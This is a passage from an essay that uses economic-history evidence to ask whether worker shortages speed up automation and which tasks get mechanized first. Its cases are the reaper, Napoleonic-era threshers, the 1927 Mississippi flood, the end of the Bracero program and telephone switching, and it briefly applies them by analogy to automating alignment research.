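Olmstead also questioned David's arithmetic. He first reported that correcting two numbers in the calculation more than doubled the threshold, then conceded in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979) that the increase was about 93 percent. That would raise the threshold from 46 acres to about 89, more than three times the average wheat acreage in 1849–53. A threshold that high makes the boom hard to explain unless farmers shared reapers.

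David also wrongly assumed that the reaper hardly changed between 1833 and the 1870s. It began as a crude, heavy and unreliable machine, and manufacturers improved it a great deal. A better machine saves more days of work, so farmers may buy it even if labor is no scarcer than before. The acreage David treated as a cause of adoption may also have been partly a result of it. A writer in an 1862 government report observed that farmers with reapers could sow more because they no longer had to worry about finding extra workers at harvest.

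David's threshold model worked better in Ontario, where Pomfret found no evidence that farmers shared reapers between 1850 and 1870 and could predict the spread of reapers fairly well from the sizes of farms. But improvements to the machine explained most of that spread. Changes in the scale of farming came second, and changes in the cost of labor relative to machines mattered least.

Farmers who replaced workers with a reaper also needed horses to pull it, as Olmstead points out in *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*. By the end of the war, the Union states had 21 percent fewer horses and mules than they would have had if prewar growth had continued. These animals had probably become more expensive too, so higher wages were a weaker reason to buy a reaper than they seemed. An employer short of experts faces a similar problem if a machine needs expert supervision.

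### What else an employer can do

An employer who is short of workers can raise wages, train people, redesign the work, or produce less instead of buying a machine. One of these options may be more profitable even when the machine would pay for itself.

Raising wages to attract new workers may also mean paying existing workers more. Suppose a farmer hires 100 days of labor at a wage of 1 per day and needs 40 more, but new workers will come only for 1.5. If only the newcomers get the higher wage, the extra days cost 60, the same price as a machine that would save 40 days of labor. But if the existing workers demand the same raise, the wage bill goes from 100 to 210, so the extra days cost 110 and the machine is much cheaper. In general, employers with large staffs have more reason to avoid raising wages, since more people would get the raise.

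An employer deciding whether to train someone has to consider whether a machine will soon be able to do the job, as well as the risk that the trainee will leave. There is little point in spending two years training someone for a job that a machine will probably do by then. If many employers train fewer people for this reason and the machine arrives late or works badly, they will have fewer skilled workers than if nobody had expected the machine.

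Employers can redesign the work so that scarce specialists spend more of their time on tasks that require their skill. If ten specialists spend half their time on routine tasks, handing those tasks to ten half-time assistants could free as much specialist time as five new specialists would provide. This works best when the routine tasks are easy to separate from the rest. An assistant doesn't help if explaining a task takes the specialist as long as doing it.

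Employers who are short of workers often find it easiest to produce less, which can hide the shortage. A farmer who expects too few harvest workers can sow fewer acres, and then has no vacancies to fill and no reason to offer higher wages. According to Rhodes, before American farmers had reapers, the labor available at harvest limited how much they could grow. On a farm like that, a reaper might not replace anyone. The same workers could bring in a larger crop, so the farmer would gain from the extra grain and not from lower wages.

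## What happened when workers became scarce

An employer who is short of workers may buy a machine for some other reason. A rise in the price of grain, for example, can make farmers want both more workers and more machines. Machines can also come first, and the laborers they put out of work then leave the district. To isolate the effect of scarcity, economists study places that lost workers for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a war, a flood or a new law. They compare places that lost many workers with similar places that lost few.

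### British farms during the Napoleonic Wars

Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. The Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 men in 1792 to about 160,000 in 1812, and the army reached 200,000 in 1813. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) estimates that, at their peak, the armed forces had taken 10 to 14 percent of the country's adult male workers.

Recruiters took far more men from some districts than from others. Few outsiders moved in to replace them, partly because laborers who left their home parish lost their right to poor relief. In 1811, districts with above-average recruitment had 3.6 percent more women per man than the rest. Caprettini's *Where have all the workers gone?* quotes a Yorkshire writer who reported in 1800 that wages had generally risen by 20 to 25 percent because the army and navy had taken so many men.

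Threshing took up about half of all farm labor between November and March. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle had invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it was expensive and unreliable. At first only farmers in the north, where wages were higher, bought many. During the wars it spread south. An official survey of Dorset in 1812 gave "a scarcity of labourers" as the main reason farmers there used it.

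To test whether Dorset was typical, Voth and colleagues needed to know where the recruits came from and where the machines were. They took recruits' birthplaces from army and navy personnel records, including those of 262 ships. They found the machines mostly in newspaper advertisements for farm sales, which usually listed any included with the farm. Their data cover 4,875 machines of ten types in more than 10,000 parishes between 1790 and 1830.

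Seven of the ten technologies, including threshers, reapers and horse-drawn rakes, did work that people had done by hand. The other three, including the turnip cutter, prepared animal feed. Farmers had done little of this before, so these machines created work instead of saving it. Comparing the two kinds helps test whether a shortage of workers led farmers to buy machines. A rich or inventive district would probably buy more of both kinds, but a district that was merely short of workers should buy more of only the labor-saving kind.

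That is close to what Voth and colleagues found. Before any adjustments, districts with more recruits had more machines of both kinds. After they adjusted for population, banks, soil, the number of farms for sale and other factors, the link with labor-saving machines remained, while the link with the other machines almost vanished. Army recruitment alone was still linked to somewhat more of the other machines, but the link was only a third as strong.

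This pattern could still arise if threshing machines put laborers out of work and left them with little choice but to enlist. Voth and colleagues therefore looked for an *instrument*, which here means something that affected recruitment but had no other connection with farm machinery, and chose the depth of the sea.

Each navy captain had to find his own crew. Captains often anchored offshore and sent men in small boats to raid pubs and seize recruits. Between 51 and 86 percent of the sailors in the records served against their will. The largest warships needed about 15 meters of water to anchor, and the small boats had a limited range. Villages near deep water therefore tended to lose more men than similar villages on shallow coasts.

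Smithdon and Clackclose, two districts in Norfolk, illustrate the comparison. They were 32 kilometers apart and had equally good land, about a thousand people each, and almost the same share of workers in farming. Smithdon was 2.4 kilometers from deep water, and Clackclose was 39 kilometers from it. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose. Voth and colleagues found 14 labor-saving machines in Smithdon and 7 in Clackclose.

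They then made the same comparison for all districts within 15 kilometers of the coast. A one-standard-deviation increase in naval recruitment, a typical difference between districts, raised the number of labor-saving machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. In Caprettini's simpler terms, doubling recruitment led to one extra machine. Recruitment had no clear effect on the other kinds of machine.

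Several checks support the use of sea depth. Distance to deep water did not predict how many men joined the army, which had no need of anchorages, or where the main commercial ports were. Where the navy had recruited nobody, this distance did not predict the number of machines either.

The records are the weakest part of the study. Voth and colleagues had crew lists for only about a third of the navy's ships, and only about 30 percent of the sailors' entries gave a precise origin. A sailor may also have been working somewhere other than his birthplace when the navy took him. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, which Voth and colleagues think is one reason their estimates based on sea depth are much larger than those from the simple comparison. They may be right, but the size of the gap makes the exact figures less trustworthy than the direction of the effect.

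Farms also needed people who could build and repair the machines. Voth and colleagues used apprenticeship records from 1710 to 1791 to find places with mechanics such as wheelwrights and watchmakers. Rural districts with more than one such apprentice were almost three times as likely to adopt labor-saving machines as districts with none. The link between recruitment and labor-saving machines was also stronger in these districts, and in districts with banks that could lend farmers the money to buy machines.

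However, mechanics did not settle at random, and the places where they trained may have had other advantages. In the 2026 version of the paper, Voth and colleagues say only that the effect of scarcity "appears to be larger" where mechanical skills were abundant.

The machines stayed after the war, so a temporary shortage of workers had helped to bring about a permanent change. Caprettini says in the University of St.Gallen's *How the first industrial country fought its way to riches* (2026) that returning soldiers found their jobs gone and that wages remained low for more than a decade. Farm laborers destroyed machines in the Swing riots of 1830–32. The machines also improved, and in competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society held between 1841 and 1872, counties that had adopted more threshers tended to enter more productive ones.

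### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White cotton planters in the region depended on poorly paid black laborers and sharecroppers, who farmed a planter's land in return for part of the crop. Almost half the black population of the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas went to refugee camps, which local planters controlled. Guards in many camps forced black men to work and beat those who tried to escape. Planters tried hard to get their workers back, but many families left for Chicago and other northern cities.

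In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) studied 163 counties in four states, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. From 1920 to 1930, the black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and remained lower for decades. The total population hardly changed, because white workers moved in. Planters had lost cheap labor and paid more to replace it.

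In 1930, flooded counties had about as much farm equipment as expected without the flood. By 1940, the value of that equipment had grown roughly 46 to 81 percent more in a fully flooded county than in an unflooded one, depending on which other differences Hornbeck and Naidu adjusted for. Planters also bought more mules and horses, and tractors remained rare throughout the 1930s, so the switch to the newest technology was not immediate. In the 1950s and 1960s, as mechanical cotton pickers were becoming available, the number of mules and horses fell and farms grew the most.

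Tractors could have saved planters labor before the flood. Cotton farms that replaced mules and horses with tractors for planting and cultivation used about 30 percent less labor. But labor was cheap, and planters often hired workers for the whole year because they still needed many people to pick the cotton. Replacing those workers in spring saved little money if the planter had to keep them until the harvest.

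Planters didn't expect to gain from the change. If they had, farmland prices in flooded counties should have risen soon after the flood, since land that will earn more is worth more. Prices did not rise. Planters' efforts to keep their workers also suggest they preferred the old system.

The flood destroyed equipment and drove people away, so some of the new equipment may have only replaced what was lost. Hornbeck and Naidu answer that replacement would have caused a burst of buying that soon faded, whereas the gap between flooded and unflooded counties widened for years. They also found no similar rise in farm equipment in counties near other large southern rivers, which had no comparable flood. Their estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are less convincing than those for 1940, because many other things could have made the counties diverge by the later decades.

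### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942, agreements between the United States and Mexico let Mexican workers known as *braceros* do seasonal work on American farms. At its height, the program supplied almost half a million workers a year. American officials believed it held down domestic farmworkers' pay. The Kennedy administration raised the wage that growers had to offer braceros in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964.

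Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether domestic workers benefited. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farmworkers in 1955. Other states had fewer braceros or none. Clemens and colleagues calculated how much wages should have risen in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the workforce. The increase should have been about 12 percent if growers had changed nothing about their equipment, methods or crops, and about 3 percent if they had changed only how much equipment they used.

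Neither wages nor employment of domestic farmworkers rose noticeably more in the states that lost the most braceros than in other states. Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which growers who lose workers switch more of their land to a newer method that needs fewer workers per acre.

Suppose a district has 100 acres of a crop and 20 workers. Harvesting 10 acres takes 3 workers by hand or 1 by machine. The growers harvest 50 acres by hand with 15 workers and 50 acres by machine with 5. If 6 workers leave, the remaining 14 can still harvest the whole crop, with 6 of them harvesting 20 acres by hand and 8 harvesting 80 acres by machine. Each method still uses the same number of workers per acre, so an extra worker adds as much as before and growers have no reason to pay more.

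Without a machine, 20 workers could harvest about 67 acres, and the 14 who remain could harvest only about 47. Growers would compete for workers, and wages would rise until it became more profitable to plant something else or leave the land empty. Growers would then produce less of the crop.

After 1964, growers mechanized where they had a suitable machine and cut output where they had none. In the version published in 2018, Clemens and colleagues list less labor-intensive technology and changes in the mix of crops among the important reasons wages did not rise. Two growers who lost the same share of their workers could therefore respond differently, one by buying a harvester and the other by growing less.

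Clemens and colleagues call their evidence for the role of technology suggestive. Wages would also have stayed flat if growers had found other workers, so flat wages do not prove that machines replaced the braceros. The shock was also less sudden than it looks, because growers had known since 1962 that braceros were becoming more expensive and may have begun to prepare.

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, examined whether the end of the program also led to new inventions. San compared 16 crops, in which the foreign share of seasonal labor in 1964 ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce. San used a computer search to assign each of 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing technology, from 1948 to 1985, to the first of these crops it mentioned.

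After the program ended, the number of patents for a crop rose by 3.3 percent for each additional percentage point of foreign labor the crop had used. A crop that had depended on foreign workers one standard deviation more than another (about 16 percentage points) gained almost three extra patents a year, compared with an average of about four before 1965. When San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often, the increase was 2.3 percent per percentage point. The increase was strongest in harvesting, which used the most labor, while patents for working the soil did not clearly increase.

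Patents began to rise right after the program ended and reached their new level within three or four years. San thinks some of the inventions must have been finished or nearly finished already, and that the expected shortage encouraged inventors to act. But patenting stayed higher for at least 15 years, so San concludes that most of the effect came from new inventions. Some of the later patents may have been improvements to the early machines, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

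Sixteen crops is a small sample, and a patent doesn't guarantee that the machine works in a field. San also had to infer which inventions saved labor, because patents don't always say so. One patent for a mechanical grape harvester contains none of the words "labor," "work," "job" or "replace." Still, the results changed little when San used other ways of assigning patents to crops, or used a crop's distance from Mexico to predict how many braceros its growers had hired.

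These inventions did not make up for the lost workers. Farm values in counties that had depended more on braceros fell relative to those in other counties in the same group of states, and had not recovered by 1982.

### Emigration, quotas and disease

Studies of other shocks also find that scarcity can encourage technological change, though not everywhere. In the nineteenth century a large part of Sweden's population left for the United States. Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022), in *Mass Migration and Technological Change*, used damaging frosts and the distance to emigration ports to identify departures that had little to do with local industry. Places that lost more people later produced more patents. This increase may not be due to scarcity alone, because emigrants also send home money and news of foreign methods, which could encourage invention even where labor is plentiful.

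In the 1920s the United States set quotas that sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2022) compares areas whose immigrants had come mostly from the restricted countries with areas where few had. After the quotas, farmers in the affected areas turned to more capital-intensive farming, with more equipment. City employers mostly found other workers, including Americans from elsewhere and immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover. Mining, which had relied heavily on immigrants, shrank.

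Voth and colleagues caution that in studies like this one and Hornbeck and Naidu's, farmers who bought more equipment may have bought more of the same kind rather than adopted a new technology. The extra mules in Mississippi are an example.

In *Labour Scarcity and Productivity*, Marczinek (2026) studies a plague that struck 55 of 594 northern European regions between 1708 and 1712, before most modern machinery existed. Among the affected cities with records, the median death rate was 36 percent. Marczinek used Danish toll records to track the regions' exports. In plague regions, the share of exports that took a lot of capital to produce rose by 10 percentage points, from an average of 6.6 percent. Those regions' share of foreign markets rose by about one percentage point, from 0.9 percent. These effects lasted almost a century, although the population recovered in about four decades.

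Regions with serfdom did not benefit. Labor was scarcest in the cities, but serfs had no right to move there, so landowners in the countryside kept plenty of workers and had little reason to change. The study's main weakness is that Marczinek inferred productivity from trade. Another is that the outbreak followed armies through a major war, although only seven of the plague regions were also besieged.

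The evidence from France is less favorable. In *Labor Scarcity, Technology Adoption and Innovation*, Franck (2022) studied the country's nineteenth-century cholera epidemics, which killed many more people in some areas than in others. Deaths from cholera encouraged new technology in agriculture but discouraged it in industry, and Voth and colleagues describe the results as ambiguous.

American manufacturing might explain why industry could respond differently. Immigrants tend to settle near earlier arrivals from the same country, and Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, in *People and Machines*, used this pattern to predict which counties would gain more illiterate workers between 1860 and 1930. Until about 1880, having more of these workers gave factories reason to use more capital, because the machines of the time needed many unskilled people to run them. After about 1890, new machines increasingly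 did the work of unskilled people. A shortage of unskilled workers would therefore have discouraged investment in machinery in 1870 and encouraged it in 1910. This reversal fits the distinction between labor-complementary and labor-saving technology. However, literacy is a crude measure of skill and reveals little about differences among the most skilled workers.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026) finds that, in modern economies, countries and regions with lower birth rates have more labor-saving patents and faster productivity growth. This is evidence against the view, which Marczinek says is common in current policy debates, that scarce labor slows economic growth because firms that cannot hire cannot expand and higher wages make it harder to compete with foreign producers. To rule out other explanations, the paper also uses differences in how many people countries lost in the Second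 World War. It finds that the decline in the number of young people mattered, not the decline in total population.

A labor shortage can speed up mechanization and still leave employers worse off than if they had kept their workers. After the Bracero program ended, inventors patented more harvesting technology, but growers who had no machine produced less, and affected farmland lost value.

### When a shortage brings in machines

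These cases support the premise that a shortage of workers brings in machines, but only when a usable machine already exists or is nearly finished. Meikle invented his thresher seven years before the war with France began, and tractors were on sale before the Mississippi flooded. The fastest inventors after 1964 had probably done much of the work beforehand. Where growers had no machine, the shortage reduced the harvest. A shortage can encourage people to invent a machine, but employers who are short of workers this year cannot wait for it.

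Employers also need people who can run the machine and keep it working. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes mainly from the English districts with many mechanics, but it makes sense because a broken thresher saves no labor. Engineers can sometimes design machines that don't need skilled maintenance. Lafortune and colleagues mention canning machines that replaced expensive skilled workers and needed only unskilled workers to maintain them.

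A shortage has less effect when employers can easily find other workers. City employers found them after the immigration quotas, and serfdom let rural landowners avoid the problem altogether. Even in the Mississippi counties, where planters did mechanize, white newcomers replaced many of the lost workers.

The speed of the response varied widely. Farmers in southern England adopted the thresher within the two decades of war, and patents rose within a few years of the end of the Bracero program. In the flooded counties, the difference in equipment was still small three years after the flood and became large only by 1940. None of these studies measured whether employers mechanized too soon. They show that scarcity can speed up adoption, which must be true for a shortage to cause premature automation but does not establish that it will.

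Farming is probably a favorable setting for the premise that labor shortages lead to automation. As San points out, there are reasons to think new technology saves labor more often in agriculture than elsewhere, and the evidence from manufacturing is much more mixed. The workers who became scarce were also mostly laborers doing routine physical work, while mechanics were still available.

In alignment research, by contrast, the scarce people are the senior researchers. If AI agents need them, as threshing machines needed mechanics, the English evidence gives little reason to expect the shortage to speed up automation. The canning machines are the better precedent if agents can do the senior researchers' work.

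## Which tasks were mechanized first

An employer who buys a machine usually mechanizes one task and leaves people to do the rest. The employer might start with the task for which workers are hardest to find, or with the task that machines already do well. In alignment research these are different tasks. AI companies will try to automate the judgment of senior researchers early if they choose by scarcity, but they will start with other work if they choose by what machines can do, however badly they need senior people.

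Under the adoption rule, a machine that costs m and saves h days of work pays for itself once the daily wage exceeds m / h. Suppose a thresher costs 60 and saves 60 days, so it breaks even at a wage of 1, while a reaper costs 60 and saves 30 days, so it breaks even at a wage of 2. If the wage for all farm work rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the farmer buys the thresher first and the reaper later. If the wage rises faster, the farmer buys both machines sooner but in the same order. The order changes only if the labor shortage raises the wage for one task more than for the other. For example, if harvest workers cost 2.5 a day but the winter workers who do the threshing still cost 0.8, the farmer should buy the reaper and keep threshing by hand.

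### Grain: winter work before the harvest

Grain farmers mechanized threshing before cutting, even though they needed the most workers at harvest, when they had only a few weeks to cut the crop before it spoiled. Threshing could wait for the winter, when there was less to do. Scarcity of workers therefore did not decide the order. Meikle's threshing machine spread through southern England during the Napoleonic Wars, while reapers, as Voth and colleagues note, remained rudimentary for some time and did not sell widely in America until decades later.

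Threshing is easier to mechanize than reaping. Workers bring the crop to the thresher, so it can stay in one place, where horses, a waterwheel or a steam engine can drive it. Knocking the grain loose from the straw takes a lot of force but little precision. A reaper has to cross uneven ground and cut stalks that the wind may have flattened. It also has to work during the harvest, and if it breaks in August, part of the crop may rot. A farmer whose thresher breaks in December can repair it and carry on.

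Threshing also took a great deal of labor that machines could save. When the Poor Law Commission, which was investigating relief for the poor, asked about the effects of threshing machines in 1832, a respondent in Burnham, Buckinghamshire, answered that a machine did in two months what had taken the men ten, and that farmers employed fewer people as soon as they began using one.

The same order has appeared elsewhere. In *Agricultural mechanization and sustainable agrifood system transformation in the Global South*, a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Daum (2022) distinguishes *power-intensive* tasks, which need a lot of energy, from *control-intensive* tasks, which need careful decisions. The first group includes threshing, milling and plowing, and the second includes weeding, milking, and harvesting fruit and vegetables. Farmers typically mechanize the power-intensive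 tasks first because those tasks take more labor and the machines for them tend to cost less. Many parts of Asia had motorized their pumping, threshing and milling by the 1950s and 1960s.

Daum also distinguishes stationary tasks from mobile ones, and urgent tasks from ones that can wait. Farmers can share a stationary machine more easily, as the American threshing crews did, especially if they don't all need it in the same week. Both distinctions are reasons to expect threshing to be mechanized before reaping, although Daum counts both tasks as power-intensive.

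These categories summarize what farmers have usually done and do not rule out scarcity as a cause. Pingali writes in *Agricultural Mechanization* that more intensive farming created bottlenecks in preparing land, harvesting and threshing, which machines relieved. The tasks that suited machines were therefore often the ones for which farmers lacked power. England is the more useful case because the worst shortage came at harvest, but the first successful machine worked in winter.

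Farmers adopted reapers before mowers, which cut grass for hay. The two machines do similar work, so the difference between power and control does not explain the order. Scarcity might explain it if farmers lost more from uncut grain than from uncut grass, but grass might also have been harder to cut by machine. Voth and colleagues report the sequence without testing either explanation.

### Cotton: the task that held back the others

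Plowing was the obvious first job for a tractor. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, it needed more power than any other farm task, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for it. By one estimate, plowing took 60 percent of the power a wheat grower used in a year. Meanwhile, people still picked cotton and corn by hand.

Mechanical cotton pickers came into wide use decades after tractors. Picking is control-intensive because the bolls on a plant open over several weeks, and the picker has to take the fiber from the open ones without gathering too many leaves and stems.

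The lack of a picking machine also made the tractor less useful, since planters often kept their workers all year to have enough at harvest. Suppose a planter needs 6 workers in spring and 10 at harvest, and so employs 10 all year. A tractor that reduces the number needed in spring from 6 to 2 saves no wages, because the planter still needs 10 at harvest. Now suppose a mechanical picker reduces the number needed at harvest from 10 to 3. The planter still has to employ 6 people for the spring work, but adding a tractor reduces that to 3 and saves three people's wages.

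In this example, the planter waits to buy a tractor because the value of mechanizing one task depends on who does the next task. Someone who studied plowing alone would expect the planter to buy one right away.

Horses and mules stayed on American farms partly because of the harvest, but also because a farmer with healthy animals had little reason to replace them all at once. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode treat buying a tractor as a decision about replacing existing capital, and conclude that the shift to tractors was far faster than historians had generally thought. Some of the apparent slowness may therefore be due to farmers sensibly keeping the animals they already owned while they could still work.

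### Tomatoes: changing the crop to suit the machine

In the early 1960s, more braceros worked on tomatoes grown for sauce and ketchup than on any other crop. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favors less immigration, lists the harvest of these tomatoes among the work that growers mechanized after the bracero program ended. The timing suggests that the labor shortage led growers to adopt the mechanical harvester, but its development had begun much earlier.

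Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began trying to breed a tomato that machines could harvest in 1942, the year the Bracero program started. According to UC Davis' *Gordie C. Hanna*, he kept the idea to himself at first. Few colleagues supported it when they heard about it. They doubted it would work and worried about its effect on farmworkers. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) reports that the engineer Coby Lorenzen and his colleagues had joined the effort by 1949.

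Their early machines failed in many ways. de la Peña (2013) describes tomatoes that would not come off the vine and turned to sauce inside the machine's shaker. Other tomatoes did not move properly up the conveyor belt or had skins too thin to survive being thrown into a bin. Colleagues found the attempts "highly amusing". The industry had heard that the Bracero program might end but still did not make automation a priority well into the 1950s.

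Hanna solved this by changing the tomato. A hand crew can return to a field as more fruit ripens, but a machine that tears up the vine can harvest each plant only once. He therefore selected plants whose fruit ripened at about the same time and was firm enough to survive the handling. The new tomatoes were also blockier, which kept them from rolling off the harvester, according to UC Davis's *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters*. UC Davis's accounts differ by a few years on when the partnership succeeded, but the machine and the tomato were both ready by the early 1960s.

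Growers then adopted the machine quickly. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) reports that in 1965, the first season without braceros, 232 harvesters could pick about a quarter of the tomato crop. By 1970, machines harvested 95 percent of California's processing tomatoes. Growers had to change their fields as well as their plants, because the harvester needed flat ground and rows at least 600 feet long to reduce the time spent turning.

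Growers mechanized the picking of tomatoes but left the sorting to people. At least eight workers rode on each harvester and removed debris, according to The Henry Ford's *Mechanizing the Tomato Harvest*. Labor per ton fell gradually in later years as engineers refined the machines and breeders improved the plants.

Canneries could accept a rougher harvest because they were going to crush or cook the tomatoes anyway, but shoppers notice bruises on fresh tomatoes and lettuce. Lettuce growers had depended on foreign workers more than the growers of any other crop in San's study, yet crews went on cutting head lettuce by hand for decades. If labor scarcity alone had decided the order, lettuce should have been among the first crops harvested by machine.

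### Telephone calls: small towns, then large cities

In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, introduced its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why it took so long, given that the company had plenty of capital, employed skilled engineers and made its own equipment.

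Small independent telephone companies used Strowger's switch first, especially in rural areas where it was hard to provide operators around the clock. A village might have only a few calls a night but still need an operator awake to connect them. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved service. Its operators were fast and accurate, and machines took about another decade to match them.

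AT&T began automating in large cities. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a network of 100 subscribers has 4,950 and one of 45,000 has more than a billion. In a small exchange, one operator could take a request and connect the call. In a large city, the operator who answered usually had to pass the call to a second operator to complete the connection, and sometimes a third had to help.

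Feigenbaum and Gross model the cost of manual service as proportional to the number of possible connections, which for a large network is about Q²/2. If automation reduces the cost per possible connection from c to c′ and the equipment costs F, it pays when

(c − c′) × Q²/2 > F

The smallest network worth automating therefore has

Q* = √(2F / (c − c′))

If the equipment costs 50,000 and saves 0.001 per possible connection, the company should automate any exchange with more than 10,000 subscribers. A city with 100,000 subscribers would save about 5 million, and a town with 1,000 would save about 500. If higher wages doubled the saving per connection, the threshold would fall to about 7,100. More towns would qualify, but the largest cities would still come first.

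This formula probably exaggerates the advantage of size, because nobody calls every other subscriber. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the United States grew about tenfold, but the number of calls grew only about sixfold. Large cities still adopted automatic switching first, as predicted. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

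AT&T's managers said that a shortage of operators was one of their reasons for automating. In 1930 one of them predicted that the company would need most of the young women in American cities if it kept growing. AT&T made the shortage worse by hiring mainly young, white, American-born women. To test whether scarcity affected the order in which cities were automated, Feigenbaum and Gross looked at how many young women already had jobs, and found that automation did not come earlier where more of them did. However, the share of working young women who were operators had been rising rapidly in cities that were about to automate. AT&T's own growing demand was making operators scarce there, so the effects of scarcity and size cannot be fully separated in this case.

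Even in the large cities, AT&T could not simply swap operators for switches. Operators also helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote billing tickets. Removing them meant changing telephones, directories, buildings, bookkeeping and prices. Customers had asked for an exchange by name and then given a four-digit number, but they could not enter a name on a numeric dial. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the numbers, so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

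Feigenbaum and Gross model this problem with two linked tasks that cost less if a company does both by hand or both by machine. Suppose the pair has a base cost of $1.00, a machine saves 10 cents on each task, and using the same method for both saves another 15 cents. Doing both by hand then costs 85 cents, automating one costs 90 cents, and automating both costs 65 cents. A company that tried the machine on only one task would correctly conclude that doing so lost money.

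AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have affected its pace. But Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, and a state postal service ran the telephones in both countries.

Automation also started with the simplest calls. In cities with up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by almost half after the switch to dial. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. The cuts were smaller among operators aged 26 or older, and Feigenbaum and Gross think this is because the remaining work needed more skill and experience. The number of managers and quality-control workers grew slightly, while total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 percent.

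### Factories, one operation at a time

The four cases could be exceptions, since historians tend to write about memorable machines. In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to compare work by hand with work by machine. His staff spent five years on *Hand and Machine Labor*, a much broader record that covers 672 products and services, most of them factory goods. For each one they compared a producer that used traditional methods with one that used modern machinery. They listed every operation in order, with the time it took, the workers, the tools and the source of power.

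Wright could not add up the results because there were too many for the methods of his day. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the data and analyzed the factory goods. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, studied 4,405 tasks that appeared in both the hand and machine versions of a product. Factories used steam or water power for 55 percent of these tasks. On average, the factory needed about a sixth of the labor time that hand production did.

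A factory that made garden rakes used machinery for some tasks, but not for inspection or supervision. Six men did 16 operations. One man cut the iron to size with water-powered shears, which took 2 minutes and 24 seconds for a dozen rakes. The man who inspected the rakes and oversaw the shop spent 24 minutes per dozen and used no tools.

To find out what made an operation suitable for a machine, Atack and colleagues took the main verb from each description of the hand work and asked an expert in the history of technology whether a machine could have done each activity by 1900. The most common activities the expert thought machines could do were cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying, which are all repetitive. The most common ones the expert thought machines could not do were making, putting, overseeing, finishing and marking, which varied from case to case and relied on human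 judgment.

Atack and colleagues' figures imply that factories had mechanized about 61 percent of the operations in the first group and about 28 percent of those in the second. Repetition clearly mattered, but the test is partly circular, because an expert who knows which machines existed by 1900 will tend to call the work those machines did feasible to mechanize. Factories still did almost 40 percent of the feasible operations by hand, so a machine was often not worth buying or did not suit the particular product.

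Like the tomato breeders, manufacturers of men's shoes made their task easier by changing the product, in this case by making it uniform. A shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a wooden form, called a last, for each shoe. This took about 54 minutes per pair. Factories skipped the fitting and bought lasts in standard sizes, which they could use for thousands of pairs, but the buyer no longer got a shoe made for his own foot.

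Factories also divided the work more finely. The shoemaker did 72 operations and the factory did 173, of which 80 used steam power. Across all products, factories used power for 62 percent of the tasks they created by dividing a hand task, compared with 47 percent of the tasks they left whole. Dividing a job may have separated the repetitive parts from the parts that needed judgment, but factories may also have divided jobs where they planned to use a machine.

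Mechanization also created new tasks. A third of all factory tasks had no equivalent in the workshop, and about a fifth of these consisted of supervising people or inspecting and packing the product. The shoemaker knew whether his own shoe was good, but in a factory nobody was responsible for the whole shoe, so the owner had to pay someone to check it.

Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories rather than choosing at random. They recorded which operations had been mechanized by the 1890s and which had not, but not the date of each change, so the study provides little evidence about the order within each group. It also does not measure how scarce each kind of worker was.

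### Five predictors

Five features of a task help to predict how early employers will mechanize it:

- volume, or how much labor the task takes across all the employers who might buy the machine;
- uniformity, or how similar one repetition is to the next;
- cheap inspection, or how easily someone can notice that the machine has made a mistake;
- tolerance of damage, or how little a typical mistake costs;
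- whether the producer can change the product to suit the machine.

Each of these affects m / h, the cost of the machine per day of work saved. With greater volume, one machine saves more days of work and inventors have more buyers. Uniform work needs a simpler machine. Inspection and damage count toward the machine's cost because the employer pays for both. Changing the product can improve several of these features at once. Hanna's tomato, for example, was more uniform and harder to bruise than the old one.

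The evidence is strongest for volume and uniformity, which the telephone records and Wright's survey cover with thousands of observations. The evidence for tolerance of damage comes mainly from the contrast between crops grown for canning and crops sold fresh. The evidence for easy inspection is less direct. A caller who reaches a wrong number notices at once, and a farmer can look for grain left in the straw. When inspection was harder, employers still mechanized, but they had to add workers to inspect the output, such as the sorters on the tomato harvester and the factory inspectors.

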